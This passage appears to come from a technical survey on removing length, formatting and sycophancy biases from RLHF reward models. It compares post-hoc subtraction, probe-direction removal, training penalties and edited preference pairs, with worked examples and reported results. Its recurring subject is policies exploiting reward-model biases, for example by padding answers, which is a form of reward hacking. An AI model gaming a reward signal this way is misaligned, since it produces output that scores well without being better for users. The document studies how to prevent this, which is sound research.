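The full correction had a higher win rate in all four settings than the weaker corrections, which were tried in steps from γ = 0 upward. Here the reference data came from the starting policy, and DPO drew no new responses during training, so the correction was never applied to responses outside the data used to estimate it.

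The same approach works for style. Correcting for the number of headers, lists and bold phrases raised the RewardBench score by 1.86 points on average. Correcting for length and formatting together raised it by 2.58, less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two features overlap, and that the joint method weights them equally when measuring similarity between responses.

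The curve fixes the shape of the correction, but pooling is still a problem because the regression combines responses to all prompts. In the example with prompts A and B, a flexible enough curve would still attribute the higher scores for prompt B to length. In a later best-of-N test, Fein and colleagues found that the method nearly eliminated the pooled correlation but not the within-prompt one.

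### Removing a direction inside the model

Fein and colleagues' own method never counts words. It changes the final hidden state h, the list of numbers from which the reward model's last layer computes the score. The researchers collected these states for wordy and concise correct solutions to the same math problems. They subtracted the average concise state from the average wordy one and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p, which they call a probe. The correction removes the part of every hidden state that lies along it:

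h′ = h − α (p·h) p

Here α is the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes that part completely. To remove several biases, the method first makes the probes perpendicular to one another.

If the last layer is linear, with weights w, this again subtracts slope times feature. The score falls by α (w·p)(p·h), where w·p is the slope and p·h is the feature, the model's internal measure of wordiness. With α = 1, wordy and concise solutions have the same average hidden state after the correction, and therefore the same average score. This makes the corrected reward uncorrelated with the label "wordy" on the data used to build the probe. Because each problem supplies one solution of each kind, differences between problems cancel, as they do in a within-prompt fit. But the corrected reward may still correlate with the number of words, on these data or any others.

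The table shows two tests of the length probe. The first repeats the math test described earlier, where the gap is accuracy when the correct solution is wordy minus accuracy when it is concise. The second applies the same probe to the broader RewardBench 2 and measures the pooled rank correlation between reward and length.

| Reward model | Math gap before | Math gap after | RewardBench 2 correlation before | RewardBench 2 correlation after |
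|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | +0.8 | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 0.465 | 0.496 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 0.267 | 0.305 |

On the math problems, the gap shrank for every model, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed for the four newer models, but DeBERTa's fell from 49.5% to 45.8%, slightly worse than chance.

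On RewardBench 2, the probe removed most of DeBERTa's correlation with length but increased the correlation for the other four models. The increase was clearest for AllenAI-Llama-8B, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. The probe was trained on math problems, where this model gave long responses lower scores, so the correction raised their scores. On RewardBench 2, the model's scores already rose with length, and the same correction made them rise faster.

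Fein and colleagues see this as the intended effect, a partial reversal of developers' overcorrection for length. They may be right, because a pooled correlation can overstate length bias. But the figures are equally consistent with a model that penalizes length on math problems and rewards it elsewhere, in which case the probe made the bias worse outside mathematics. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 also fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, the largest drop among the newer models, which is slight evidence against their interpretation. A within-prompt correlation on RewardBench 2 would be a better test.

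Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues do not consider this drop meaningful because it is significantly smaller than five percentage points. That margin is generous, since they report that about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

Probes also work on some style biases. One that separates hedged answers from direct ones cut the average accuracy penalty for hedging a correct answer from 9–31 points, depending on the model, to less than four points in either direction. Bias toward stated confidence was harder to correct. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct and incorrect answers and measured the rank correlation between the level a reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 for Skywork-Qwen-8B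 but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength kept Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation at its original level. The full correction evidently removed useful information contained in that model's preference for confident answers.

### Subtraction also changes the scale

Subtracting a feature usually makes the rewards less spread out. If ρ is the correlation between reward and length on the reference data, regressing reward on length alone and subtracting the fitted value multiplies the standard deviation of the reward by √(1 − ρ²). For ρ = 0.7, the factor is 0.71.

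As the bread example showed, the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β. Shrinking all score differences to 71% of their size therefore has the same effect as raising β by 40%, and the policy stays closer to the starting policy in every respect, including those that matter for quality. A designer who compares training before and after a correction at the same β might then credit the correction with a drop in length that came partly from weaker training.

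When Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 fell from 10.68 to 7.64, while accuracy rose from 85.4% to 86.0%. If all score differences shrank in the same proportion, accuracy would be unaffected, but training on the corrected reward would be like training on the original with β raised by 40%.

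The spread of the reward can also grow when a designer fits a joint regression but subtracts only one feature's term. Suppose the reward is length − bold, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The two effects mostly cancel, so the reward has a variance of 0.4. Subtracting the length term leaves −bold, which has a variance of 1.

Lamparth and colleagues multiply the corrected reward by a constant c that restores its original size on the reference data. Training on the unscaled corrected reward with penalty β gives the same optimal policy as training on the rescaled one with penalty cβ. Rescaling therefore lets a designer compare the original and corrected rewards at the same β, so that a difference between the policies reflects which responses the correction favors.

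They measure size over the pooled data, but the policy responds only to differences within prompts, so the standard deviation within prompts is the better one to match. In the example with prompts A and B, the pooled correction reduces the pooled standard deviation by 30% but increases the standard deviation within each prompt by 71%. Restoring the pooled standard deviation would steepen the within-prompt slope further, from −1.71 to −2.45.

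Scale also explains why one fixed penalty doesn't suit every reward model. Huang and colleagues measured how far a reward model's win rates moved when they told the same language model to be brief or detailed. With the penalty of 0.001 points per character, this shift ranged from 12.1% to 37.8% across eight reward models. With the fitted curve, which adapts to each model's scale, it ranged from 9.0% to 11.8%.

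Some training algorithms rescale rewards themselves. Implementations of PPO often divide rewards by their standard deviation in the current batch. As Lamparth and colleagues note, this makes the effective β depend on the spread of rewards among the policy's latest responses, so it changes during training. GRPO normalizes separately for each prompt. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) gives the formula for the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages response i:

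Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation over the group of responses to one prompt. Multiplying all rewards by a constant does not change the advantages, so GRPO needs no overall rescaling. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small correction. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that a length term added to the reward enters the advantage with a fixed weight, even when the original reward barely distinguishes the responses. Suppose three responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens have the same score, and the correction subtracts 0.01 points per hundred tokens. Their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, and a correction a hundred times larger would give the same advantages. On prompts like this one, where the original reward had no length bias, the entire training signal comes from the correction.

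### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

A correlation of zero means only that the best-fitting straight line is flat. Suppose responses of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens to a prompt score 1, 4, 5, 5 and 5, roughly the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found. The best-fitting line rises 0.9 points per hundred tokens, and subtracting that trend leaves scores of 0.1, 2.2, 2.3, 1.4 and 0.5. These scores are uncorrelated with length but still depend on it. They peak at 200 to 300 tokens, then fall by 0.9 points with each extra hundred tokens. If a policy wrote only responses of 300 tokens or more, the corrected reward would penalize length.

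Subtracting a curve fitted within prompts can make the average reward the same at every length, but the reward may still depend on length in other ways. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers are short and always score 0, while the other half are long and score +2 or −2 with equal probability. The average is zero for both lengths, so subtracting a fitted line or curve changes nothing. Yet with β = 1, the optimal policy gives long answers 79% of the time, because optimization raises the probability of the +2 answers far more than it lowers the probability of the −2 answers. Best-of-N selection with N = 8 picks a long answer about 90% of the time. The designer wants this shift toward long answers if the +2 answers really are better, but not if the score differences are noise.

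Independence is a stronger condition, requiring the whole distribution of rewards to be the same at every length. Removing one direction from the hidden states doesn't ensure this. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell wordy solutions from concise ones using the hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained another. The second classifier ranked a random wordy solution above a random concise one 51% of the time for AllenAI-Llama-8B, close to chance, but 77% of the time for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Even linear concept erasure, which aims to remove everything a linear classifier could use, can leave nonlinear traces. Any remaining information about the feature affects the reward only if the last layer responds to it.

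The formula for the optimal policy shows how much independence is needed. For a given prompt x, the policy's share of responses with length z is

π(z | x) = π₀(z | x) · E[exp(r′/β) | x, z] / Z(x)

where the expectation covers the starting policy's responses of that length to that prompt. Training leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged exactly when this expectation is the same at every length. Independence of reward and length within each prompt is enough to ensure that, but a zero correlation or a flat average is not. The condition also applies to the starting policy's responses, so meeting it on other reference data guarantees nothing.

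## Training the reward model not to depend on the feature

A designer can train a reward model whose scores don't depend on length, instead of correcting a finished one. Some methods add a penalty to the training loss that grows as scores depend more on length. Others keep the usual loss and change the preference pairs, so that length no longer helps predict which response wins.

### Penalties on the correlation with length

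Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put two output layers on a shared language model. One produces a quality score q and the other a length score ℓ. For a chosen response c and a rejected response d, training minimizes

−log σ(q_c + ℓ_c − q_d − ℓ_d) + λ₁ · (|ρ(q, length)| − ρ(ℓ, length)) + λ₂ · |w_q · w_ℓ|

The first term is the usual preference loss, applied to the sum of the two scores. The other terms train ℓ to correlate with length and q not to, as in the adaptive method of Bu and colleagues, which builds on ODIN. Here ρ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch, calculated separately for chosen and rejected responses, and w_q and w_ℓ are the weights of the two layers. The policy then trains on q alone.

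On test data, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the quality score must still have favored the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the uncorrected model, so the bias seems to have shrunk less than the correlation suggests. The 73% figure comes from accuracies that Chen and colleagues reported separately for two groups of pairs. When annotators chose the longer response (66% of pairs), the score agreed with them 82.4% of the time. When they chose the shorter one, it agreed 45.4% of the time, and so favored the longer response in the other 54.6%.

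The penalty uses a correlation pooled across prompts, which training can reduce without changing the preference loss by shifting all the scores for a prompt equally. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens that score 1, 2 and 3, and another has responses of 500, 600 and 700 tokens that score 5, 6 and 7. Lowering every score for the second prompt by about 4.67 points makes the pooled correlation zero, but longer responses to each prompt still score higher, so the policy would learn to write long answers just as before. Chen and colleagues did not test whether this happened, but it would explain their figures.

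Chen and colleagues trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm, and compared them at equal response lengths. Above 210 tokens, GPT-4 gave higher win scores to the best policies trained on the quality score than to the best ones trained on the uncorrected reward, even when the latter also used a length penalty and a cap on rewards. Eight students who rated answers of similar length also favored the policies trained on the quality score. The method is not guaranteed to work on responses outside the training data, and Chen and colleagues note that the covariance between reward and length can keep changing during reinforcement learning.

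Zhao and colleagues replaced the straight line with a learned curve in their method, FiMi-RM. They first train an ordinary reward model, with its length bias intact. A small network f then learns to predict the reward from length alone. After that, the two models take turns, eight training steps at a time:

- f changes to maximize |ρ(r, f(length))|
- r changes to minimize |ρ(r, f(length))| − log σ(r_c − r_d)

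For a given reward model, the curve over length that correlates most with the reward is the average reward at each length. If even that curve has no correlation with the reward, the average must be the same at every length. Like subtracting a curve afterwards, this does not guarantee that the reward is independent of length, and shifts in reward between prompts can help satisfy the condition.

Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 30,000 pairs of helpful and harmless dialogue. Annotators chose the longer response in 58% of pairs. The last column below is calculated from the models' accuracies in the same way as for ODIN.

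| Base model and method | Accuracy, longer response chosen | Accuracy, shorter response chosen | Share of pairs in which the model favors the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
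| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

FiMi-RM favored longer responses about as often as the annotators did, or slightly less often. Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses and to label 8,000 existing pairs for DPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting responses with those from the starting policy.

| Length-controlled win rate (mean tokens) | Uncorrected | Length penalty | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
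|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of 8 | 68.3% (148) | 69.2% (144) | 71.4% (115) | 72.6% (125) |
| Gemma2-9B, best of 8 | 62.9% (179) | 62.7% (158) | 63.5% (168) | 66.7% (123) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 58.6% (254) | 57.7% (227) | 58.9% (244) | 62.2% (174) |
| Gemma2-9B, DPO | 57.4% (267) | 57.8% (250) | 58.0% (214) | 59.5% (189) |

FiMi-RM had the highest win rate in all four settings, by one to four points. But neither test had the reward model score responses from a policy already trained on its scores. Best-of-8 selection used the starting policy's responses, and DPO used pairs already in the dataset. Zhao and colleagues left out PPO because of the compute it requires and its sensitivity to hyperparameters.

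### A penalty on mutual information

Mutual information measures any kind of dependence between two variables, and it is zero only if they are independent. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use it in a method called DIR. Let b record whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, and let Δh be the difference between the reward model's final hidden states for the two. A small classifier p learns to predict b from Δh. The reward model then minimizes

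−log σ(r_c − r_d) + λ · [log p(b | Δh) − average of log p(b′ | Δh)]

where b′ runs over the labels of all pairs in the batch. The bracket is large if the classifier finds the true label much more plausible than the labels of random pairs. Averaged over the batch, it estimates an upper bound on the mutual information between b and Δh, provided that the classifier is accurate. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would encourage dependence, but the text makes the intention clear.)

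DIR compares two responses to the same prompt, so shifting all scores for a prompt by the same amount does not reduce the penalty. If Δh and b were independent, the reward model would be equally accurate whether the better response was the longer or the shorter one. But the label b does not record how much longer a response is, so the score could still depend on the size of the difference.

In the main length test, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, so length still accounted for 22% of the variance in scores, compared with 28% before. This was the lowest correlation of any method Li and colleagues tested. They measured it on RM-Bench, a benchmark of chat, math, code and safety prompts, after training on Skywork's preference pairs, in which the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones. The remaining correlation could come from length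 bias that the penalty did not remove, differences between the two datasets, or differences between prompts that have no effect on a policy. Measuring the correlation within prompts on both datasets would help to tell these apart. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced the correlation further, but accuracy on RewardBench dropped considerably.

DIR improved the policy more than one might expect from the small change in correlation. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO and compared its answers with those of a GPT-4 model. Its length-controlled win rate was 19.7% with DIR, 13.2% with Skywork's uncorrected reward model and 10.6% with the adaptive method of Bu and colleagues. With a weaker starting policy, the three rates were 5.5%, 3.9% and 5.1%. Training with DIR raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 62.8% to 66.2%, but about three quarters of that gain came from one trivia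 test, on which the policy trained with Skywork's model also improved greatly.

DIR also reduces formatting bias. Li and colleagues added false preferences to clean data, so that 0.7% of pairs favored bold text over the same text without it and 1.4% favored lists. That was enough for an ordinary reward model to prefer bold responses 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. Deleting the false pairs reduced the bias about as much, but left the model less accurate in all four RewardBench categories.

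Penalizing length and sycophancy together reduced each bias less than penalizing it alone. With sycophantic phrases in 40% of the training examples, the correlation with length was 0.481 without a penalty, 0.424 with a length penalty and 0.445 with both penalties. Accuracy on pairs where the worse answer flattered the user was 82.6% without a penalty, 88.6% with a sycophancy penalty and 84.4% with both.

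*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the hidden state into a causal part, which predicts preference, and a non-causal part. It keeps information about the reward out of the non-causal part with gradient reversal, which updates the model in the direction that makes predictions of the reward from that part worse. Like the other penalties, this acts only on the training data, so a policy that writes responses unlike those data can bring back the reward model's dependence on the feature.

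### Changing the preference pairs

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) keeps the preference loss but adds pairs in which one response was written for a different prompt. For "Why does bread rise?", a 40-word answer about yeast might be paired with a 110-word answer about the Berlin Wall. The relevant answer is labeled the winner regardless of its length. If the other answer is drawn at random, it will be longer about as often as shorter, so length does little to predict the winner.

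The causal assumption is that quality depends on how a response relates to its prompt, while an artifact such as length affects preference the same way for every prompt. *RRM* reports better test accuracy and better policies, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the pairing effective. But the new pairs may be so easy to rank that training on them doesn't remove a preference for padding. Suppose a reward model gives ten points for relevance and one point per hundred words. A relevant answer that is a hundred words shorter than an irrelevant one still leads by nine points, so the model predicts the winner with 99.99% confidence, and training on that pair barely changes the weight on length. The assumption also fails where the right length depends on the prompt, as with the Berlin and sourdough questions.

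Kim and colleagues object that such random pairs control length and content too loosely to separate the two, and they raise the same objection to the response-conditioned training of Cai and colleagues (2025). Crome, a method by Srivastava and colleagues (2025), also uses extra data to separate quality from style. All such methods rely on the assumption that the new pairs differ only in the intended way.

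Kim and colleagues edit responses directly. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer and used GPT-4o-mini to write about 945,000 variations. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. A length-divergent pair matches A with A′, a version with the same content shortened to the length of B. If the model prefers A to B but B to A′, the researchers attribute its preference for A to length and add "B beats A′" to the training data. A content-divergent pair matches A with a version of equal length but worse content, and the model should prefer A.

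By this test, 47% of the original pairs showed length bias. The test assumes that an editor can change a response's length without changing its content, and that any preference between responses of equal length reflects content. But shortening an answer often removes some content, and the test would then count a preference for that content as length bias. An automatic check for preserved meaning rejected fewer than 1% of the rewrites, so either the rewrites were very good or the check was lenient. The verdicts at equal length came from a reward model rather than people.

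After training on 412,286 edited pairs, a 3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the shorter response in 49.3% of the pairs where people did, up from 24.9%. ODIN reached 46.3% on the same base model. But the model trained on edited pairs scored 50.6% on RewardBench, about what guessing would give, and the uncorrected model scored 48.6%. The reward models seem too weak for these figures to show that the correction preserved their ability to judge content.

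The policies suggest that some judgment survived. The researchers trained each policy with PPO and used an AI judge to compare its answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| Uncorrected reward | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| Edited pairs | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

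Shorter answers alone can't explain the high win rate, because the ODIN policy's answers were about as short but won much less often. The table also shows that ODIN's success in its original experiments doesn't carry over to every model and dataset.

Edited pairs can cover responses that natural data lack, such as a short answer with 200 words of padding. They are therefore more likely than a correlation penalty to keep working when the policy changes. But they only help with the kinds of edits the editor made, at lengths similar to those in the training data.

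### Which independence to require

An ideal reward model would give a response the same score if only its length changed. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines this property precisely. Let X(z) be the text that would have appeared if the nuisance feature, such as length, had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

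Training can't impose this condition directly because we never observe both versions of a natural response. But invariance implies certain patterns in ordinary data, and a penalty during training can enforce those. Veitch and colleagues prove that the implied pattern depends on how the data were generated. Below, Z is the feature and Y is the label.

| How the data arose | What invariance implies |
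|---|---|
| The label causes the text | f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same label |
| The text causes the label, and an outside factor affects both Z and Y | f(X) is independent of Z overall |
| The text causes the label, and someone selected examples by Z and Y | f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same label, if the link between Z and Y is purely spurious |

Annotators read two responses before choosing one, so in preference data the text usually causes the label. That points to overall independence, but only if nobody selected the pairs by length and label together. Curators select pairs this way when they remove some to reduce a preference for long answers. If, in addition to this selection, an outside factor such as topic affects both length and preference, the theorem supports neither condition.

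Enforcing the wrong independence condition can make the problem worse. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers on product reviews in an experiment where the label caused the text, then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones, which should not have affected the predictions. Requiring overall independence made the classifiers more sensitive to the swaps, while requiring independence within each label made them less sensitive.

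Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied both conditions to reward models. They sort responses into bins by length and minimize

−log σ(r_c − r_d) + λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′)

where the sum covers all pairs of bins. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two whole distributions, so it also detects differences that leave the average unchanged. The unconditional version compares all responses in each bin. The conditional version compares chosen responses with chosen ones and rejected with rejected.

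Their sycophancy test shows why the distinction matters. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. A perfect reward model might give every chosen response a score of 1 and every rejected response a 0. Its average score would be 0.8 for responses with the phrase and 0.2 for those without it, so the unconditional penalty would push it away from the correct scores. Among chosen responses alone, the phrase makes no difference to the score, so the conditional penalty is zero.

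After PPO, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with the uncorrected reward, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty. On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced bias toward particular concepts, but it also lowered accuracy on reviews that mention those concepts to 56–61%, compared with 72–76% for the uncorrected reward and 86–89% for the unconditional penalty.

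For length, they trained Llama-3-8B policies on the Alpaca dataset with PPO. Both versions had higher win rates at a given length than an uncorrected reward with a length penalty. But if longer answers in the data really are better, the unconditional penalty has the same problem with length as with the phrase. Both versions also compare rewards across prompts, so reward shifts that depend only on the prompt can reduce the penalty.

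### How far an invariance guarantee reaches

Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor that is best on the training data is also best on new data. Among other conditions, the new data must have the same causal structure and the same mix of labels as the training data, and differ only in how an outside factor or a selection rule links the feature to the label. The theorem generally does not cover policy optimization, because policy optimization changes the content of responses as well as the link between length and preference.

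Exact invariance would still protect against padding, because padding would not change any response's score. But a penalty enforces only a pattern that invariance implies, and Veitch and colleagues show that a predictor can satisfy that pattern without being invariant, for example if some values of the feature are missing from the training data. Length values are missing in this way when the policy writes 800-word answers but the reward model was trained only on answers of up to 500 words.

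Invariance can also remove useful information. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which helps readers more. An invariant predictor ignores the extra detail even if it is useful in every setting. An invariant reward model would likewise ignore the feeding schedule in a longer sourdough answer.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to recover the unbiased information in a text. They assume that hidden variables generate each text through an invertible function. Some of these variables depend on a known feature S, such as length, and the rest, Z_C, are independent of it. They prove that the data determine Z_C, up to an invertible transformation, if changes in S affect the dependent variables strongly enough. Two values of S are enough. A reward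 model that uses only Z_C can't respond to S.

In practice, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a few numbers and reconstructs it. Its loss is

reconstruction error + β · KL(encoding of the text ‖ distribution expected given S) + λ · HSIC(Z_C, S)

With a suitable kernel, HSIC is another measure of dependence that is zero only when the variables are independent. A small reward model is then trained on Z_C with an ordinary preference loss.

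A second theorem covers unknown biases. It requires several annotators who all care about every unbiased variable and have no bias that they all share. If every annotator likes long answers, the method will treat length as part of quality.

Ng and colleagues varied the strength of the spurious link in the test data and reported each model's lowest accuracy. On sycophancy, it was 63% for their method, 54% for that of Wang and colleagues and 47% for an uncorrected model. On product reviews, where one concept was correlated with praise and another with criticism, the figures were 60%, 34% and 31%. Ng and colleagues used small language models and did not test length or train a policy. The guarantee would extend to a trained policy's responses if they were generated by the same function as the training data and stayed within that data's range. It also assumes unlimited data and a perfectly fitted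 autoencoder.

### Subtraction or retraining

Subtraction gives the designer more control than a training penalty does. Anyone can check the sign and size of a within-prompt slope, its effect on the reference data is exact, and refitting it takes seconds. A penalty only trades dependence against accuracy, and the designer learns after training how much dependence remains. Retraining need not take long (DIR took 67 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 50 for an ordinary reward model), but the designer has to repeat it and recheck the model's accuracy whenever the reference data change.

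Published comparisons don't settle whether retraining a reward model works better than correcting it afterward. Retraining did better than length penalties in experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, but those penalties were a fixed amount per token, which Huang and colleagues had already found much less effective than a fitted curve. *HARVE* (2026) edits the last layer of a finished reward model, removing the part of its weights that lies along directions associated with reward hacking. By contrast with the length penalties, this edit did better than fine-tuning, making reward models more robust across the eight tested, but the benchmark covers 13 kinds of reward hacking, not length bias in particular.

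The best argument for retraining is that subtracting the effect of length from a reward model's scores can't teach the model anything new. If the model has learned only to count words, subtraction leaves every response with the same score. Training on new pairs of equal length teaches the model some other difference between good and bad answers, and edited pairs can include padding that no natural response contains. Retraining therefore makes most sense when a reward model's accuracy falls to near chance on pairs of equal length. If it remains accurate on those pairs, subtraction is the simpler choice.

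A designer can also retrain the reward model first and then subtract any within-prompt slope that remains. ODIN's quality score would have been a good candidate for this, since it still favored longer responses.

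## Choosing the reference data, and why the answer depends on it

Subtracting a slope and training with a penalty both remove the length dependence found in a particular set of prompts and responses. The same reward model can have a different slope on another set, sometimes with the opposite sign.

### One curve, many slopes

Suppose the part of a reward that depends on length is 4L − L², where L is length in hundreds of tokens. It rises up to 200 tokens and then falls. Write L = m + u, where m is the mean length in the reference data and u is a response's distance from that mean. Then

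4L − L² = (4m − m²) + (4 − 2m)u − u²

If the lengths lie symmetrically around m, u² is uncorrelated with u, and the fitted slope is 4 − 2m. Reference data centered on 100 tokens therefore give a slope of +2. Subtracting 2L leaves 2L − L², whose slope on those data is zero. But among responses centered on 300 tokens, the correction changes the slope from −2 to −4, doubling the existing penalty on length.

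Suppose the starting policy responds to a prompt with 200, 300 or 400 tokens equally often, and β = 2. The optimal policy averages 250 tokens under the original reward and 221 under the corrected one. A correction fitted on these three responses would have added two points to the reward per hundred tokens and kept the average at 300.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the best-fitting line depends on the distribution of the regressor (here, length) if and only if the true relation is not a straight line. So two studies can report different slopes for the same relation without either having made a mistake. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) adds that the intercept changes too.

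Matching the mean length is not enough, because real response lengths are rarely distributed symmetrically. If 80% of the reference responses have 50 tokens and 20% have 300, the mean is still 100 tokens, but the fitted slope on the same curve is +0.5 instead of +2.

A good fit over a narrow range of lengths is also weak evidence that the line holds outside that range. From 90 to 110 tokens, the fitted line is within 0.01 points of the curve, but at 300 tokens it is off by four points. Buja and colleagues warn that a narrow range makes a wrong model look right.

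The curve is invented, but real ones also bend. Zhao and colleagues found one that flattened at about 100 tokens, and all the policies they trained with DPO wrote replies that averaged well over 100 tokens. A line fitted to short replies would have subtracted too much at those lengths. Fitting a curve solves this problem wherever the reference data contain enough responses, but it doesn't help with the problems below.

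### A shift in mean length that reverses the correction

Lamparth and colleagues work out a case in which the reference data determine whether a correction helps or hurts. It has three abstract features, which are easier to follow as length, confidence and quality. True reward is quality alone, while the learned reward is

length + confidence + quality + length²

Every feature has mean zero and variance one among the starting policy's responses. Length correlates at 0.3 with confidence and 0.2 with quality, and β = 4. The reference data have the same variances and correlations and can differ only in mean length. The last two columns compare the policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the uncorrected reward.

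| Mean length of reference data | Fitted length slope | Change in confidence | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as starting policy | +1.00 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| 1.5 standard deviations shorter | −1.40 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

The last column comes from a formula: subtracting a slope g changes average quality by −g · C/β, where C is the covariance of length and quality under the trained policy. The squared term doubles this covariance from 0.2 to 0.4, so subtracting a slope of +1 lowers average quality by 0.4/4 = 0.10. With the shorter reference data, g is negative, so the correction adds to the reward for length, and quality rises.

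Lamparth and colleagues fit these slopes without an intercept, but the reversal also occurs when an intercept is included. The slope is then 1 + 2m, where m is the mean length of the reference data, so it changes sign at m = −0.5 instead of about −0.35 and reaches −2 at m = −1.5. Without the squared term, the slope would be +1 on any reference data.

In this example, the reference data that match the starting policy give the worse result. Longer responses are slightly better, so a correction that shortens them lowers quality. The mismatched data produce a correction with the wrong sign, which happens to help. Matching the reference data to the policy improves the estimate of the slope, but it doesn't help a designer decide whether to correct for length.

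Even with the matched data, the slope doesn't stay at zero. After training on the corrected reward, the policy's mean length is 0.25 standard deviations above where it started, and the squared term gives the corrected reward a slope of +0.5 among the trained policy's responses.

### Topics, formats and annotators

The slope can also depend on the data even when reward is linear in length for every prompt. Suppose 100 extra tokens lower the score by 0.5 on coding prompts and raise it by 1 on requests for advice. If response lengths are equally varied on both, the within-prompt slope per 100 tokens is +0.25 when the two kinds of prompts are equally common and −0.2 when 80% are coding prompts. Prompts with more varied response lengths also get more weight. If the two kinds are equally common but length has four times the variance on advice prompts, the slope is +0.7.

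Lamparth and colleagues used the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to sample 64 responses to each prompt in two sets: general instructions from AlpacaEval and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The table shows the average within-prompt correlation they found between reward and length, before any correction.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.297 |
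| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | +0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.024 |

Three of the five correlations change sign. Some values are so close to zero that the sign change may be noise, but a correction fitted to Skywork-Llama-8B on general instructions would clearly be too strong for math.

The responses matter as much as the prompts. On grade-school math, AllenAI-Llama-8B gave lower scores to wordy solutions in Fein and colleagues' test, but its scores in the table rise slightly with length. One possible reason is that a wordy rewrite adds only words to a correct solution, whereas a longer attempt by a small model may contain steps that a shorter one skips.

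Length can interact with another style feature in the same way. Suppose the reward includes 0.2 · L · B, where B is the number of bold phrases and is unrelated to length. The length slope is then 0.2 times the average number of bold phrases. If the reference responses have one bold phrase each, the estimated slope is 0.2 points per hundred tokens. If the policy learns to write six per response, the slope on its responses is 1.2, and the correction removes only a sixth of it. Adding L · B to the regression would solve this, but the designer has to think of it, and the number of such products grows quickly with the number of features. Buja and colleagues note that when a regression has several features, comparing datasets one feature at a time may miss the differences that matter.

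Annotators affect the correction less directly. When a designer regresses a finished reward model's scores on length, relabeling the same responses doesn't change the slope, because the regression doesn't use the labels. The labels matter if they decide which responses enter the reference data, if a training penalty conditions on them, or if the designer wants to keep as much length preference as annotators show. In that last case, if the reward rises by 1 point per hundred tokens and an equivalent slope fitted to human choices is 0.6, the designer would subtract 0.4. If a language model labeled the responses instead and its choices implied a slope of 0.9, the designer would subtract only 0.1.

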